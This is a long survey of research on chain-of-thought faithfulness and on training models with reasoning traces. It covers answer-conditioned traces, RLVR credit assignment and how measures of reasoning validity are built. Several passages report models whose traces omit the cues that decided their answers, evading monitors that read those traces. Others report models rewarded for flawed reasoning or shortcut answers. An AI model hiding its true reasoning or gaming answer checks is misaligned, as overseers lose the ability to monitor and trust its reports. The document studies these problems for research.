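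Paired questions work only where one answer determines the other. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated search for unmentioned influences on decisions about hiring, loans and university admissions. A language model proposes attributes that might matter, and a program flags those that significantly change the decisions without being cited in the traces as reasons. Across seven models, the search found known biases, such as gender and race, and less expected ones, such as Spanish fluency and the formality of the writing.

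### Training models to report influences

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, reward traces that help a reader predict how the model would answer a different prompt. A model answers a question that contains a cue. A second model, the simulator, reads the question, trace and answer, and predicts what the first model would answer without the cue. The trace earns a reward if the prediction is right, so it has to mention the cue's influence if and only if the cue changed the answer. If a trace leads the simulator to a wrong prediction, the first model rewrites it to state the influence and then trains on the new version.

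Before gpt-oss-120b was trained to report such influences, a monitor reading its traces on a set of logical inference questions caught only 12 percent of the cases in which a cue had changed the answer. After training, the monitor caught 87 percent, with false alarms in fewer than 3 percent of the other cases. The low rate of false alarms suggests that the model had not simply learned to report a cue's influence in every trace. The model also improved on kinds of cue that it had not seen in training.

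Training helped less with other changes to the prompt. When the altered prompt was a related question, for example with "most" changed to "least", predictions improved by only about 2 points. Training also did little for cues that argue against an option. For Qwen3-235B, a score that balances detections against false alarms rose from 34 to 72 percent for cues in favour of an option, but only from 53 to 57 percent for cues against one.

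The reward does not discourage models from following cues. In one example, a user described eating her husband's last doughnut and suggested that this was not morally wrong. After training, gpt-oss-120b reasoned that it was wrong, wrote that it would adjust its response to the user's view, and agreed with her. The user's influence was now visible in the trace, but the answer was the same as before training.

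### Is silence unfaithful or only incomplete?

Barez and colleagues would call a trace that omits a decisive cue unfaithful, but Zaman and Srivastava object that hint experiments measure only whether a model reports a particular influence. They would call the trace incomplete, because it can leave out the hint and still carry out the computation that the answer needs.

Their evidence comes mainly from three small models, whose traces failed to mention the hint in at least 80 percent of the influenced cases. When the researchers replaced these traces with three dots, the answer often changed, in up to 60 percent of cases in one setting. So the answer sometimes depended on traces that the hint test had marked as unfaithful. The judge that looked for mentions found only 31 percent of them, but the results held when the researchers used only traces that contained none of the hint's words.

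They also drew 128 samples per question and estimated the chance that at least one of *k* samples would mention the hint. If *c* of the *n* samples that followed the hint mention it, the estimate is

1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. For Gemma-3-4B and a hint from a professor, the chance was close to 90 percent with 16 samples. Zaman and Srivastava take the increase as a sign that single traces are incomplete. This is weak evidence, because the estimate can never fall as *k* grows. A model that mentions the hint at random in 13 percent of its traces would also reach about 90 percent, and a builder who keeps one trace per question would still usually get a silent one.

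Their best evidence comes from swapping traces between prompts. Let *x* be the plain question and *c* its trace, let *x*ₕ be the question with the hint and *c*ₕ the trace that follows it, and let *p* be the probability of the hinted answer. Averaged over questions,

direct effect = *p*(*x*ₕ, *c*) − *p*(*x*, *c*)

indirect effect = *p*(*x*, *c*ₕ) − *p*(*x*, *c*)

The indirect effect measures how much the trace written under the hint changes the answer when the hint is absent. For the professor hint, it was reliably above zero for all three small models on every dataset, even though the traces never named the hint. The hint therefore influenced the answer partly through the trace. But a trace that ends by stating the hinted answer would have this effect even if the rest were a rationalisation, because the model could copy the last line.

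A hint may also influence the answer too gradually to show up in any one sentence. *Thought Branches* (2025) raises the possibility of a subtle bias that builds up over the trace, mostly without being mentioned.

In the egg problem, the professor's note might lead the model to reread the question, notice the broken eggs and subtract 6 from 48 to get 42. The trace would then omit the reason for rereading but record the calculation that produced the answer. Or the model might take 42 from the note and add a calculation to match. The text could be the same in both cases. To tell which happened, a researcher could change the 6 in the trace to 10 and let the model continue from there. A model that relies on the written calculation would tend to answer 38, while one that relies on the note would tend to still answer 42.

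## Traces written with the gold answer in view

When a model never solves a problem, builders often show it the gold answer and ask for reasoning that leads to that answer. This produces an answer-conditioned trace, as opposed to an answer-blind trace, which the model writes from the question alone.

A model given the answer to the egg problem might write: "She should have 42 eggs left. 4 × 12 = 48, and 48 − 6 = 42. So 42." Every step is right and the trace passes the check, but a model given only the question would have to guess to begin with the answer.

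### From STaR to ReGenesis

*STaR* (Self-Taught Reasoner; Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) made the practice well known. STaR samples a trace for each problem, keeps the traces that reach the right answer, fine-tunes the original model on them, and repeats. The loop stalls when the remaining problems are all too hard for the model, so STaR adds a step called rationalisation. For each problem the model got wrong, STaR prompts it again with the right answer marked. If the new trace ends in that answer, STaR adds it to the training data without the hint, as if the model had solved the problem unaided.

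With the six-billion-parameter model GPT-J, rationalisation raised accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a set of five-option questions, from 68.8 to 72.5 percent, but on GSM8K only from 10.1 to 10.7 percent. GPT-J was often too weak to use the hint. It failed on more than 70 percent of the GSM8K training questions, and the hints produced passing traces for only another 0.5 percent.

Zelikman and colleagues also noticed a side effect of leaving some hints visible during training. The model learned to pick the marked option, which was always right, whether or not its reasoning led there. In one trace, the reasoning was that a man waiting for his wife to arrive from France would be at an airport, but the answer was "train station", the marked option.

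STaR relies on the assumption that a trace leading to the right answer is probably sound. *Certified Deductive Reasoning with Language Models* (2023) argues that this assumption fails in most logical reasoning tasks, because guessing often gives the right answer. The assumption is even weaker when the model sees the gold answer before writing the trace, because the trace then doesn't have to lead to that answer.

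*ReGenesis* keeps the gold answer further from the final text. Its model first adapts a piece of general advice to the problem, then writes a plan, and then writes a trace that follows the plan. If none of its 25 traces for a question is correct, the program repeats the process with the gold answer in the first two prompts but not the third. These retries raised the share of training questions with at least one correct trace from 96.2 to 99.4 percent, averaged over five datasets. The share rose most on the arithmetic set NumGLUE, from 89.6 to 98.2 percent. Unlike GPT-J, stronger models almost always reach an answer given in the prompt, so the check rejects few traces made with a hint.

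To test where the hint should go, the researchers gave hints for every GSM8K training question. The resulting model scored 75.7 percent when the gold answer appeared only in the planning prompts and 73.7 percent when it appeared in all three prompts. Hinting only in planning also gave higher scores on five of six other test sets, though mostly by small margins. It does not fully separate the answer from the rest of the trace, because a plan written by a model that has seen the answer can reveal it.

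### An experiment that changed only the prompt

These comparisons don't isolate the effect of seeing the answer, because hints also add problems to the training data. In *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) kept the problems the same. They had Qwen3-8B write traces for mathematics problems under two prompts. One contained only the problem, and the other added the gold answer and asked for reasoning that arrives at it. They kept only the correct traces for the 935 problems that the model solved under both prompts. They then trained two copies of Qwen3-8B with identical settings, one on each set of traces.

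The table gives the accuracy of the two trained models, or students, averaged over three training runs.

| Test set | Answer-blind student | Answer-conditioned student | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 95.4% | 90.5% | 4.9 |
| MATH-500 | 95.1% | 78.9% | 16.2 |
| Minerva (graduate science and mathematics) | 48.7% | 38.5% | 10.2 |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 71.7% | 44.4% | 27.2 |
| MMLU (2,000 questions) | 54.8% | 54.0% | 0.8 |
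| GPQA-Diamond | 37.6% | 40.2% | −2.6 |

Qwen3-8B already scored 95.2 percent on MATH-500 before any training. Training on answer-blind traces left that score unchanged, while training on answer-conditioned traces lowered it substantially. The loss was zero on the easiest problems and about 20 points on the two hardest levels.

Answer-conditioned traces were also about 5,800 characters shorter on average. To see whether length was the cause, Lee and colleagues cut each answer-blind trace to the length of its answer-conditioned counterpart, kept the correct answer at the end, and trained a third student on the shortened traces. It scored 95.0 percent, so removing part of the reasoning did no harm. Length therefore does not explain why training on the complete answer-conditioned traces did.

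The last two rows show no reliable difference. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the multiple-choice format, which lets a model select an option instead of deriving an answer. That explanation is doubtful for GPQA-Diamond, whose science questions often require long calculations. The untrained Qwen3-8B scored only 41.9 percent on GPQA-Diamond in Lee's test, far below its score in Althoubi's tests, which allowed long traces. The model may have reasoned less in Lee's test, which would hide any damage to its reasoning.

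The damage extends beyond mathematics. In a version of the experiment with programming problems, the model received a reference solution instead of an answer, and every trace in the training data ended in code that passed its tests. The answer-conditioned student still scored 9.5 points lower on one coding benchmark and 9.2 lower on another. Traces from two other model families also lowered Qwen3-8B's scores, by 14.8 and 10.2 points.

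Dataset builders seldom use hints for every problem, so the usual harm is smaller than in the main experiment. Lee and colleagues also tried a method closer to STaR, adding answer-conditioned traces only for problems that answer-blind sampling had failed to solve. These traces made up 45.8 percent of the data and lowered Qwen3-8B's score on MATH-500 from 95.2 to 91.2 percent. A weaker model's score fell by 1.5 points.

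### The instruction matters more than the answer

The prompt in the main experiment contains the answer and an instruction to work towards it. To separate their effects, Lee and colleagues kept the answer and changed the instruction.

| Instruction, with the answer visible | MATH-500 | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|
| Write reasoning that arrives at the answer | 78.9% | 16.2 |
| Derive the answer first and state it only at the end | 90.7% | 4.3 |
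| Neutral instruction, "final-check" | 93.7% | 1.3 |
| Neutral instruction, "out-of-band" | 94.3% | 0.7 |

Most of the harm therefore came from the request to justify the answer. A builder who has to show the model the answer can avoid nearly all the loss by changing a sentence or two in the prompt. Telling the model to derive the answer worked less well than saying nothing about how to reach it, perhaps because the instruction still draws attention to the answer.

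### Where the answer first appears

Lee and colleagues traced the harm to how early a trace states the answer. They measured the answer-first rate, the share of traces in which the gold answer appears within the first 20 percent of the text. It was 26.6 percent for the answer-blind traces and 47.4 percent for the answer-conditioned ones. The derive-first instruction lowered it to 36.0 percent. The gap was wider in the first 5 percent of the text, where the gold answer appeared in 13.3 percent of answer-blind traces and 41.9 percent of answer-conditioned ones.

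An answer-blind sample can also open with the answer, but an answer check cannot make such openings common. Let *q* be the question, *c* a trace and *a* the gold answer. Sampling blind and keeping the passes gives each trace the probability

*P*(*c* | *q*) × *P*(*a* | *q*, *c*) / *P*(*a* | *q*)

The traces that pass the answer check are ones the model would have written anyway, weighted by how often each leads to the right answer. If the model opens with "42" in 1 percent of its traces and half of all its traces pass, traces with that opening make up at most 2 percent of those that pass. This limit doesn't apply when the prompt contains the answer, because the prompt changes what the model writes.

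A student that trains on "She should have 42 eggs left" as an opening line learns to state an answer before working it out. This habit carried over to MATH-500 problems, where neither student was given the answer: the answer-first rate was 48.7 percent for the answer-conditioned student and 36.5 percent for the other. The answer-conditioned student also wrote about 29 percent more text and gave no usable answer on 7.4 percent of problems, compared with 0.4 percent for the other student. On problems that both students answered, it was 9.5 points less accurate.

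To test whether the early answers were responsible, Lee and colleagues split the 935 answer-conditioned traces into two groups by where the answer appeared and trained a student on each group. They also trained students on the answer-blind traces for the same problems, in case the problems in the two groups differed.

| Answer-conditioned traces | Traces | MATH-500 | Answer-blind traces, same problems | Loss in points |
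|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer in the first 20 percent | 438 | 64.2% | 94.0% | 29.8 |
| Answer later, or never in the reasoning | 497 | 86.2% | 94.8% | 8.6 |

The table comes from one training run. In two others, the gap between the answer-conditioned groups was 13 and 18 points instead of 22.

Next, they shortened each of the 438 early-answer traces by deleting only the line that first stated the gold answer, typically about 1.4 percent of the text. A student trained on the shortened traces scored 88.8 percent, recovering 24.6 of the 29.8 lost points. The rest of each trace was unchanged, so the early statement itself caused most of the loss.

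An answer check examines the end of a trace, where traces written with the gold answer in view look like those written without it. If the gold answer is 42, a trace ending in "So 42" gets full token recall whether or not it also opened with 42. A program that already searches for the gold answer could record the first match as well as the last, which would show how early the answer appears.

The position of the answer is harder to interpret in a single trace. Among the answer-blind traces for the 438 early-answer problems, 48.9 percent also contained the answer in their first 20 percent, yet the student trained on them scored 94.0 percent. A short answer such as 2 can appear in the working by chance, or a model may guess early and then test its guess. Training on such traces doesn't seem to give the student the same bad habit.

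Comparing answer-first rates with and without the answer in the prompt works better. Lee and colleagues did this for eight models, then trained each model on its own traces. The rise in the rate when the prompt included the answer correlated at 0.96 with the later loss of accuracy. A Nemotron model whose rate rose by 17.9 points lost 17.6 points of accuracy, close to the 17.4 they had predicted. The rate for a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 did not rise, and that model lost only 1.2 points. The sample is small, and six of the eight models had only one training run per condition. A ninth model, Phi-4-reasoning, had the largest rise, but both models trained on its traces fell below 5 percent accuracy, so it could not be used to test the prediction.

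*Reasoning that Travels* (2026) studies how one model uses another's trace. To find the first mention of the gold answer in traces for AIME problems, it searches for the integer as a standalone number. For multiple-choice questions and logic grids, it uses a model judge to find the first segment that states the complete answer. The judge agreed with a manual check of 50 traces from each dataset.

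### Hard problems that answer-blind sampling misses

The safest remedy is to sample traces without showing the model the answer, and to accept that some problems will yield no usable traces. Even so, the distilled Llama model fell from 77.8 to 65.8 percent on MATH-500 after training on traces it had produced this way. This approach also loses the hardest problems. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) report in *HEAL* that Qwen3-32B failed on about 13 percent of the hard problems in AIME 2025 even with 64 attempts at each.

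Their method repairs failed traces when at most one of 30 traces for a problem is correct. A program finds the step in the first third of a failed trace where the model's uncertainty rose most, goes back one step, and has the model continue from there with the gold answer in the prompt. The model wrote the opening without seeing the answer. For moderately hard problems, the method also uses ordinary traces written with the answer in the prompt from the start. It introduces the harder material in stages.

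A 14-billion-parameter student trained this way scored 54.0 percent on AIME 2024, compared with 34.2 percent for a student trained only on traces written without the answer in view, from the same sampling budget. The staged training accounts for some of the difference, since the score fell to 43.3 percent without it. AIME 2024 also has only 30 problems. Even so, hints seem to have helped this student a great deal.

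This is compatible with the losses that Lee and colleagues found. Their main experiment used the same problems in both conditions, so the hints added no new material, and their student already scored near the maximum on MATH-500. The student in Zhang and colleagues' experiment scored 19 percent on AIME 2024 before training and learned from a stronger model. For such a student, the benefit of access to harder problems can outweigh the harm from how the traces were written.

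### Filters for leaked answers

Builders who use hints usually add a filter to remove traces that rely on them. The simplest filter searches for telltale phrases. In *RoboPIN*, Huang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) generated traces for a model that helps robots reason about images. They included the correct answer in the prompt and discarded traces with phrases such as "based on the provided answer".

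The phrase filter removes only traces that explicitly mention using the answer. "She should have 42 eggs left" contains no such phrase and would pass. As in the hint experiments, a trace can follow a cue without mentioning it, and the filter selects for such traces. The pipeline also drops traces containing words of hesitation such as "wait", treating them as signs of a false start. That may remove some confused reasoning, but it also removes examples of a model detecting a mistake.

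A position filter would catch the egg trace, but it would fix only part of the problem, because the late-answer traces in the split still caused a drop of 8.6 points. It would also discard many harmless traces if a builder applied it to answer-blind data.

Zhang and colleagues look instead for sudden jumps to the answer. They score each step by

perplexity of the step / (−log *P*(gold answer after the step) + 0.01)

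Perplexity measures how unlikely the step's wording is under the model. The denominator is small when the model gives the gold answer a probability near 1 after the step. A step with a perplexity of 3 scores about 1.3 if the gold answer then has a probability of 0.1, and about 150 if it has a probability of 0.99. The program ignores the last two steps, where the answer should appear. It then takes the highest local peak in each trace and drops the worst 20 percent of traces. Without this filter, the student's AIME 2024 score fell from 54.0 to 42.1 percent.

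The filter evidently helps, but a real insight can score as high as a leaked answer, since both make the answer suddenly likely. The routine checking that often follows a solution in long traces can score as high too. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that plausible but invalid justifications may pass the filter.

### Training a model to work backwards

Korman (2026), in *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data*, tries to make traces written with the answer in view resemble those that a model writes without it and that pass the answer check. He trains a second model, called the inverse model, on the first model's correct traces, with the question and answer as input. It learns to write what the first model would have written on a successful attempt. At first the inverse model tended to ignore the answer, so he added a penalty that applied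 unless it assigned clearly higher probability to traces that led to right answers than to traces that led to wrong ones. He keeps a new trace only if the first model, given the question and that trace, reaches the gold answer.

He tested this with Qwen3-0.6B on Countdown, in which a model must combine four numbers to reach a target, as in 4 × 12 − 6 − 2 = 40. Hard problems are those that the starting model solved at most a quarter of the time. The table shows accuracy on a single attempt when all the new training traces came from one source.

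| Training traces | Countdown, hard problems | GSM8K, hard problems | GSM8K, all problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 8% | 7% | 82% |
| Answer-blind, correct only | 13% | 13% | 81% |
| Inverse model | 19% | 15% | 76% |

On Countdown, the inverse model's traces clearly helped with hard problems, though further reinforcement learning did even better on a single attempt, with 23 percent accuracy. On GSM8K, the traces had only a small advantage over traces written without seeing the answer, and overall accuracy fell by six points.

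Korman suggests that the form of the answer explains much of the difference. A Countdown answer is the full expression, which shows most of the solution, so a model can work backwards from it step by step. A GSM8K answer is a single number, which gives little information about how to reach it. His filter cannot make up for that, because a trace that merely repeats the number would also lead the first model to the gold answer.

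## What training on the surviving traces does to reasoning

Developers use the answer check in training in two ways. In rejection sampling, they fine-tune a model on the traces that pass, as Zelikman and colleagues did with STaR. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes new traces throughout training and receives a reward for each one that passes. Neither method evaluates the steps, so a trace that reaches the right answer through flawed reasoning counts as much as one with valid reasoning.

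### Equal credit for every pass

Fine-tuning makes the training text more probable. Let *R* be 1 for a trace that passes and 0 for one that fails. Rejection sampling then minimises

loss = −Σ *R* × log *p*(trace | question)

summed over all the sampled traces. In the egg problem, the plain working and the cancelling errors both have *R* = 1, so training raises the probability of "4 × 12 = 46" along with that of "4 × 12 = 48". The carried slip has *R* = 0 and drops out, although only its multiplication was wrong.

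RLVR often uses an algorithm called GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which samples a group of traces for each question and compares their rewards. Each trace gets the credit

*A* = (*R* − mean of *R*) / (standard deviation of *R*)

and the update makes the trace more or less probable in proportion to *A*. If two of eight traces pass, each pass gets +1.73 and each failure −0.58. If six pass, the values are +0.58 and −1.73. If all pass or all fail, the model learns nothing from the question. Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *Local Coherence or Global Validity?*, point out that every token in a trace gets the same credit, so the reward carries no information about which step earned it.

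Unlike rejection sampling, RLVR also makes failing traces less probable. Both methods need problems that some model can already solve. In *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (2026), the model that wrote the training traces solved 768 problems unaided, which limited rejection sampling to 768 traces. Training another model on these traces raised its high-scoring proof attempts from 20 to 29, all on the same five problems.

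### Why valid reasoning can still gain

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that rewarding only the answer favours valid reasoning all the same. As in the formula for flawed passes, *v* is the share of valid traces and *g* the chance that an invalid one reaches the gold answer. Let *h* be the same chance for a valid trace. In a large group, the average credit is

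valid traces: (1 − *v*)(*h* − *g*) / *σ*

invalid traces: −*v*(*h* − *g*) / *σ*

where *σ* is the standard deviation of the rewards. As long as *h* is greater than *g*, valid traces gain on average and invalid ones lose.

Suppose a fifth of the traces are valid and all of these pass, while the invalid ones end in a random guess among four options. Then 40 percent of all traces pass. Each valid trace gets +1.22, and so does each invalid trace that passes. Invalid traces average −0.31 only because three in four of them fail.

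That average can hide a flawed method that almost always works on the training questions. A model that computes the geometric mean when all the values are equal never fails the check, so RLVR reinforces this method as strongly as the right one. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that training can reinforce wrong reasoning in such cases. Their argument also applies to any other feature that makes a pass more likely, and they use it to explain why traces grow longer during RLVR.

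### CoT-Pass@K

Wen and colleagues wanted to explain a puzzling result about Pass@K, the chance that at least one of *K* samples has the right answer. In 2025, Yang Yue and colleagues found that models trained with RLVR beat their base models (the same models before RLVR) on single attempts, but the base models overtook them as *K* grew. Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR makes existing solutions more frequent without adding new ones.

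Wen and colleagues suspected that many of the base models' extra successes were flawed passes. Their alternative, CoT-Pass@K, counts a sample only if both its answer and its reasoning are right. If *d* of *n* samples meet both conditions, the score is

CoT-Pass@K = 1 − C(*n* − *d*, *K*) / C(*n*, *K*)

Zaman and Srivastava used this same estimate for mentions of a hint. Pass@K has the same form, except that *d* counts every right answer. If 10 of 100 samples are right and 2 of those are valid, Pass@10 is 67 percent and CoT-Pass@10 is 19 percent.

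An 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model served as judge, checking the reasoning in every trace three times for wrong calculations, faulty logic, misused concepts and missing steps. The researchers report results for traces that passed at least one check, at least two, or all three. If the judge's errors are independent, requiring all three passes should reject most of the flawed traces that a single check would accept, but a judge that misses a subtle error once may well miss it three times.

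DAPO-Qwen-32B is a version of Qwen2.5-32B trained with RLVR. On the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions, the base model caught up with the trained model on Pass@K, but the trained model stayed clearly ahead on CoT-Pass@K up to *K* = 1,024. The gap was wider on AIME 2025, whose problems appeared after the base model's training data ended. On one AIME 2024 problem, the base model reached the correct answer, 480, even though it assumed that a rhombus was a square and misplaced the intersection of its diagonals.

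The advantage was much less clear on MATH-500 and on another competition set, AMC23, where the base model needed only a few attempts to produce a valid solution. On Minerva, which includes physics and free-form answers, the trained model was no better than the base model. Part of the AIME gap may come from how much each model writes down, because the judge counts a missing step as an error even if the model could have supplied it.

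The researchers also repeated the RLVR training and tracked the share of right answers that had valid reasoning. This share rose slowly from the first steps and kept rising, whereas in FAPO's ordinary training runs the share with flawed reasoning stayed near 30 percent. After 180 steps, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly almost every time, but a substantial fraction of its responses still had flawed reasoning.

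Samineni and colleagues found a similar improvement in a model with half a billion parameters. On GSM8K problems that the model solved both before and after RLVR, its traces contained fewer errors afterwards, and up to 96 percent of them had none. But GPT-4o labelled the errors, and it was right on only 57.8 percent of a test set labelled by humans. The researchers claim only that the steps became more locally coherent, which is a weaker property than validity.

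None of this settles whether RLVR adds new abilities. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that, in arithmetic, the training changes a model's outputs without reshaping its internal representations of reasoning errors.

### Two tasks with solutions that a program can check

Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Limits of Generalization in RLVR*, avoided model judges by choosing problems with a single best solution. In one, the model picks as many non-overlapping activities as possible from a timetable. In the other, it finds the longest increasing subsequence of a list. For the list 797, 476, 335, 452, 606, the subsequence is 335, 452, 606, and the answer is 3, its length. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by rewarding only the final number, then checked whether it also gave the right sequence.

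On the timetable task, a majority vote over 256 samples gave the right number 68 percent of the time, up from about 24 percent, and the right full schedule 34 percent of the time, up from 0.4 percent. On the subsequence task, the model stopped writing out its reasoning after a few updates. It got the length right more often but remained poor at finding the subsequence itself.

Alam and Rastogi attribute the second result to shortcuts. A simple statistical model based on features of the list could explain 74 percent of the variation in the trained model's answers and none of the variation in the base model's. But some of those features come from standard algorithms for the problem, so correct answers would be predictable from them too, which weakens this evidence. The missing reasoning and the wrong subsequences are stronger evidence of shortcuts.

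Rewarding the whole sequence raised the share of correct subsequences from about 8 percent to 40 percent or more. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026), rewarding intermediate steps raised small models' CoT-Pass@1 from 0.33 to 0.64. But better sequences did not make the written steps reliable. On the timetable task, models trained on sequences often began by listing the activities in order of finishing time, the first step of the standard method. The list was exactly right only about 2 percent of the time, while the majority vote gave the right schedule more than 70 percent of the time, so the models can't have been following that list closely.

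### Does the trained model use its trace?

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested this dependence directly. Their first score averages a truncation test over the whole trace. Let *p*ₖ be the probability that the model gives its final answer after only the first *k* of *T* trace tokens. Then

causal importance = (1/*T*) × Σ JS(*p*ₖ, *p*_T)

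where the sum runs over every cut and JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for equal probabilities and increases as they move apart. For the two egg traces compared earlier, with cuts after each sentence and logarithms to base 2, the model that settled at the start scores about 0.01 and the one that settled at the end about 0.47.

The second score, sufficiency, measures whether the trace makes sense without the question. A program first deletes every exact copy of the model's answer from the trace, so that a trace can't score 1 just by ending in "So 42". GPT-4o-mini then answers from the trace twice, with and without the question, and the trace scores 1 if the two answers match and 0 otherwise. "4 × 12 = 48. 48 − 6 =" would score 1. "Multiply the boxes by the eggs and subtract the broken ones" would probably score 0, since only the question contains the numbers. A high score doesn't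 require valid steps, since the cancelling errors would also score 1.

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B separately on each of 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of automatically generated puzzles and exercises. Accuracy generally rose, but causal importance fell on 19 tasks and sufficiency on 17. Causal importance ended below 0.1 on 18 tasks. Both scores rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. Sufficiency fell on 63 percent of the remaining tasks.

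Some traces became almost empty. On a task that requires applying a series of operations to a grid of numbers, the 3B model's accuracy could improve while its trace shrank to a general plan. Llama-3.2-3B, trained on the number puzzle futoshiki, ended up writing "reasoning process here", a placeholder copied from its instructions.

To test whether the traces had helped, the researchers trained other copies of the 3B model to answer without writing a trace. On tasks where both scores had ended below 0.15, these copies were about 5 points more accurate on average than those trained with traces. On tasks where either score was high, the copies trained with traces were 18 points more accurate. So the model didn't need to write a trace on tasks where both scores were low.

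### Two remedies

The first remedy is to fine-tune the model on a few good traces before RLVR. Yu and colleagues chose eight tasks with scores near zero and had o3-mini write worked solutions as if for a student. They trained the 3B model on the reasoning without the final answers, then ran RLVR as before.

| Worked solutions | Causal importance after RLVR | Sufficiency after RLVR |
|---|---|---|
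| None | about 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18 to 0.28 | 0.45 to 0.5 |
| 64 | about 0.4 | about 0.65 |
| 512 | about 0.4 | about 0.75 |

Accuracy reached roughly 50 to 63 percent with the larger sets of worked solutions, compared with about 30 percent with none. The 3B model could evidently learn to use traces on these tasks, but rewarding only the answer had not led it to do so.

The second remedy needs no worked solutions. It adds one of the scores to the reward:

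reward = answer score + *α* × sufficiency

or the same with causal importance. Like the consistency rewards for vision-language models, this pays for a property that the answer check ignores. With a weight of 1, rewarding either score generally raised the other too, and final accuracy stayed about the same. Because a model could earn the sufficiency reward by copying the question into its trace, the researchers also scored the traces after removing paraphrases of the question, and the gains remained.

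A reward for causal importance has a similar weakness. The score rises if the model becomes unable to answer until the end of its trace, whether or not the steps in between help it reach the answer. After this training, the traces contained more concrete steps and calculations, which is some evidence against that explanation for a higher score.

### How both studies can be right

Wen and colleagues report better reasoning after RLVR and Yu and colleagues often report worse, but they measured different properties. The late working in the egg problem would pass Wen and colleagues' judge but score close to zero on causal importance. The cancelling errors would fail with the judge but could score high on causal importance, because the model used every wrong number.

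The two studies also used different tasks, but their results go in the same direction on competition mathematics. When Yu and colleagues trained the 3B model on the hardest level of the MATH dataset, causal importance rose from 0.23 to 0.51, sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42 and accuracy from 11 to 56 percent.

Wen and colleagues' formulas suggest why puzzles are different. If a model can get the answer straight from the question, it will be right about equally often after a valid trace and an invalid one. The difference *h* − *g* is then close to zero, and so is the average credit for both kinds of trace. RLVR would improve reasoning only on tasks where the answer depends on that reasoning. The comparison with models trained to answer without a trace fits this explanation.

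Model size may also contribute, since Wen and colleagues used a model ten times as large. When Yu and colleagues repeated their experiment with a 7B model, sufficiency tended to rise, although causal importance still ended near zero on some tasks. The obvious way to test the explanation is to apply both sets of measures to the same trained models, which nobody has done yet. If the explanation is right, answer-only rewards will improve the traces of newer models less, because those models can solve more problems without writing out any reasoning.

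### Training on traces that fail the check

If the answer check selects good reasoning, training on the rejected traces should do little good. *Language Models Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tested this by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on about 4,600 long traces from QwQ-32B-Preview and measuring the fine-tuned model's average accuracy on four mathematics sets.

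| Training traces | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 56.7% |
| Right answers | 66.3% |
| Wrong answers only | 63.1% |
| Right answers, 70 percent of digits replaced at random | 62% |
| Right answers, without sentences containing words such as "wait" | 63% |

Traces with wrong answers therefore produced about two-thirds of the improvement. Elsewhere, the paper gives scores for the untrained model that average 54.2 percent, and with those as the baseline the share would be closer to three-quarters.

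Disrupting the sequence of steps did more damage. The researchers split the traces into steps, then deleted some, shuffled some or replaced some with steps from other problems. As they deleted more steps, accuracy fell back to that of the untrained model. Replacing steps lowered it at least as far. Shuffling two-thirds of the steps lowered accuracy on AIME 2024 by 13.3 points, or four of its 30 problems. Models trained on shuffled traces began more than 92 percent of their responses with a word such as "Alternatively" or "Wait", even though there was no earlier step to reconsider.

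All these changes affected only the thinking part of each trace, not the final solution. A check on the final answer would therefore accept every shuffled trace and reject every trace with a wrong answer, even though the wrong-answer traces were better training material.

Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Shape of Thought*, looked for the reason. They sampled 64 solutions per problem from Gemma-2-27B-IT, sorted them by whether the final answer was right, and trained smaller models on one of the two groups or on solutions written by people. The table gives the best accuracy Gemma-2-2B reached during training.

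| Test set | Human-written | Wrong answers | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 29% | 40% | 38% |
| MATH-500 | 17% | 19% | 23% |
| MBPP (short Python programs) | 22% | 26% | 29% |
| Countdown | none available | 16% | 36% |

Taking the best result of each run inflates the scores of runs that fluctuate, so gaps of a point or two are weak evidence of a real difference. Still, on three datasets, training on model traces that ended in wrong answers gave better results than training on correct human solutions.

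One likely reason is that the style of human solutions made them harder for the small model to predict at the start of training. Having the larger model paraphrase them raised the MATH-500 score from 17 to 20 percent. The other likely reason is that a wrong answer often follows mostly sound work. Of ten wrong-answer traces the researchers read, six had only minor problems, while four of ten right-answer traces were fundamentally flawed. One of these flawed traces counted the same course selections more than once and still reached the correct total of 9. Samples of ten are far too small to give a reliable rate, but *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026), which examined 601 wrong-answer traces by hand, found that early errors typically carry through to the end. Such traces can apply a sensible method to a wrong number, like the carried slip.

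Countdown, where the answer check covers most of the solution, is the exception, with right-answer traces more than twice as useful.

Too much bad reasoning in the training data also lowers a model's accuracy. Chandra and colleagues had Gemma-2-27B-IT write thoroughly flawed solutions, with invented formulas and false lemmas, and mixed them with traces that reached the right answer. Accuracy on MATH-500 was 23 percent with no flawed solutions in the data, 18 percent when they made up a quarter of it, 14 percent at half, 12 percent at three-quarters and 8 percent when all the solutions were flawed. The untrained model scored 12 percent. Random digits did much less harm in Li and colleagues' experiment, probably because they leave the method recognisable.

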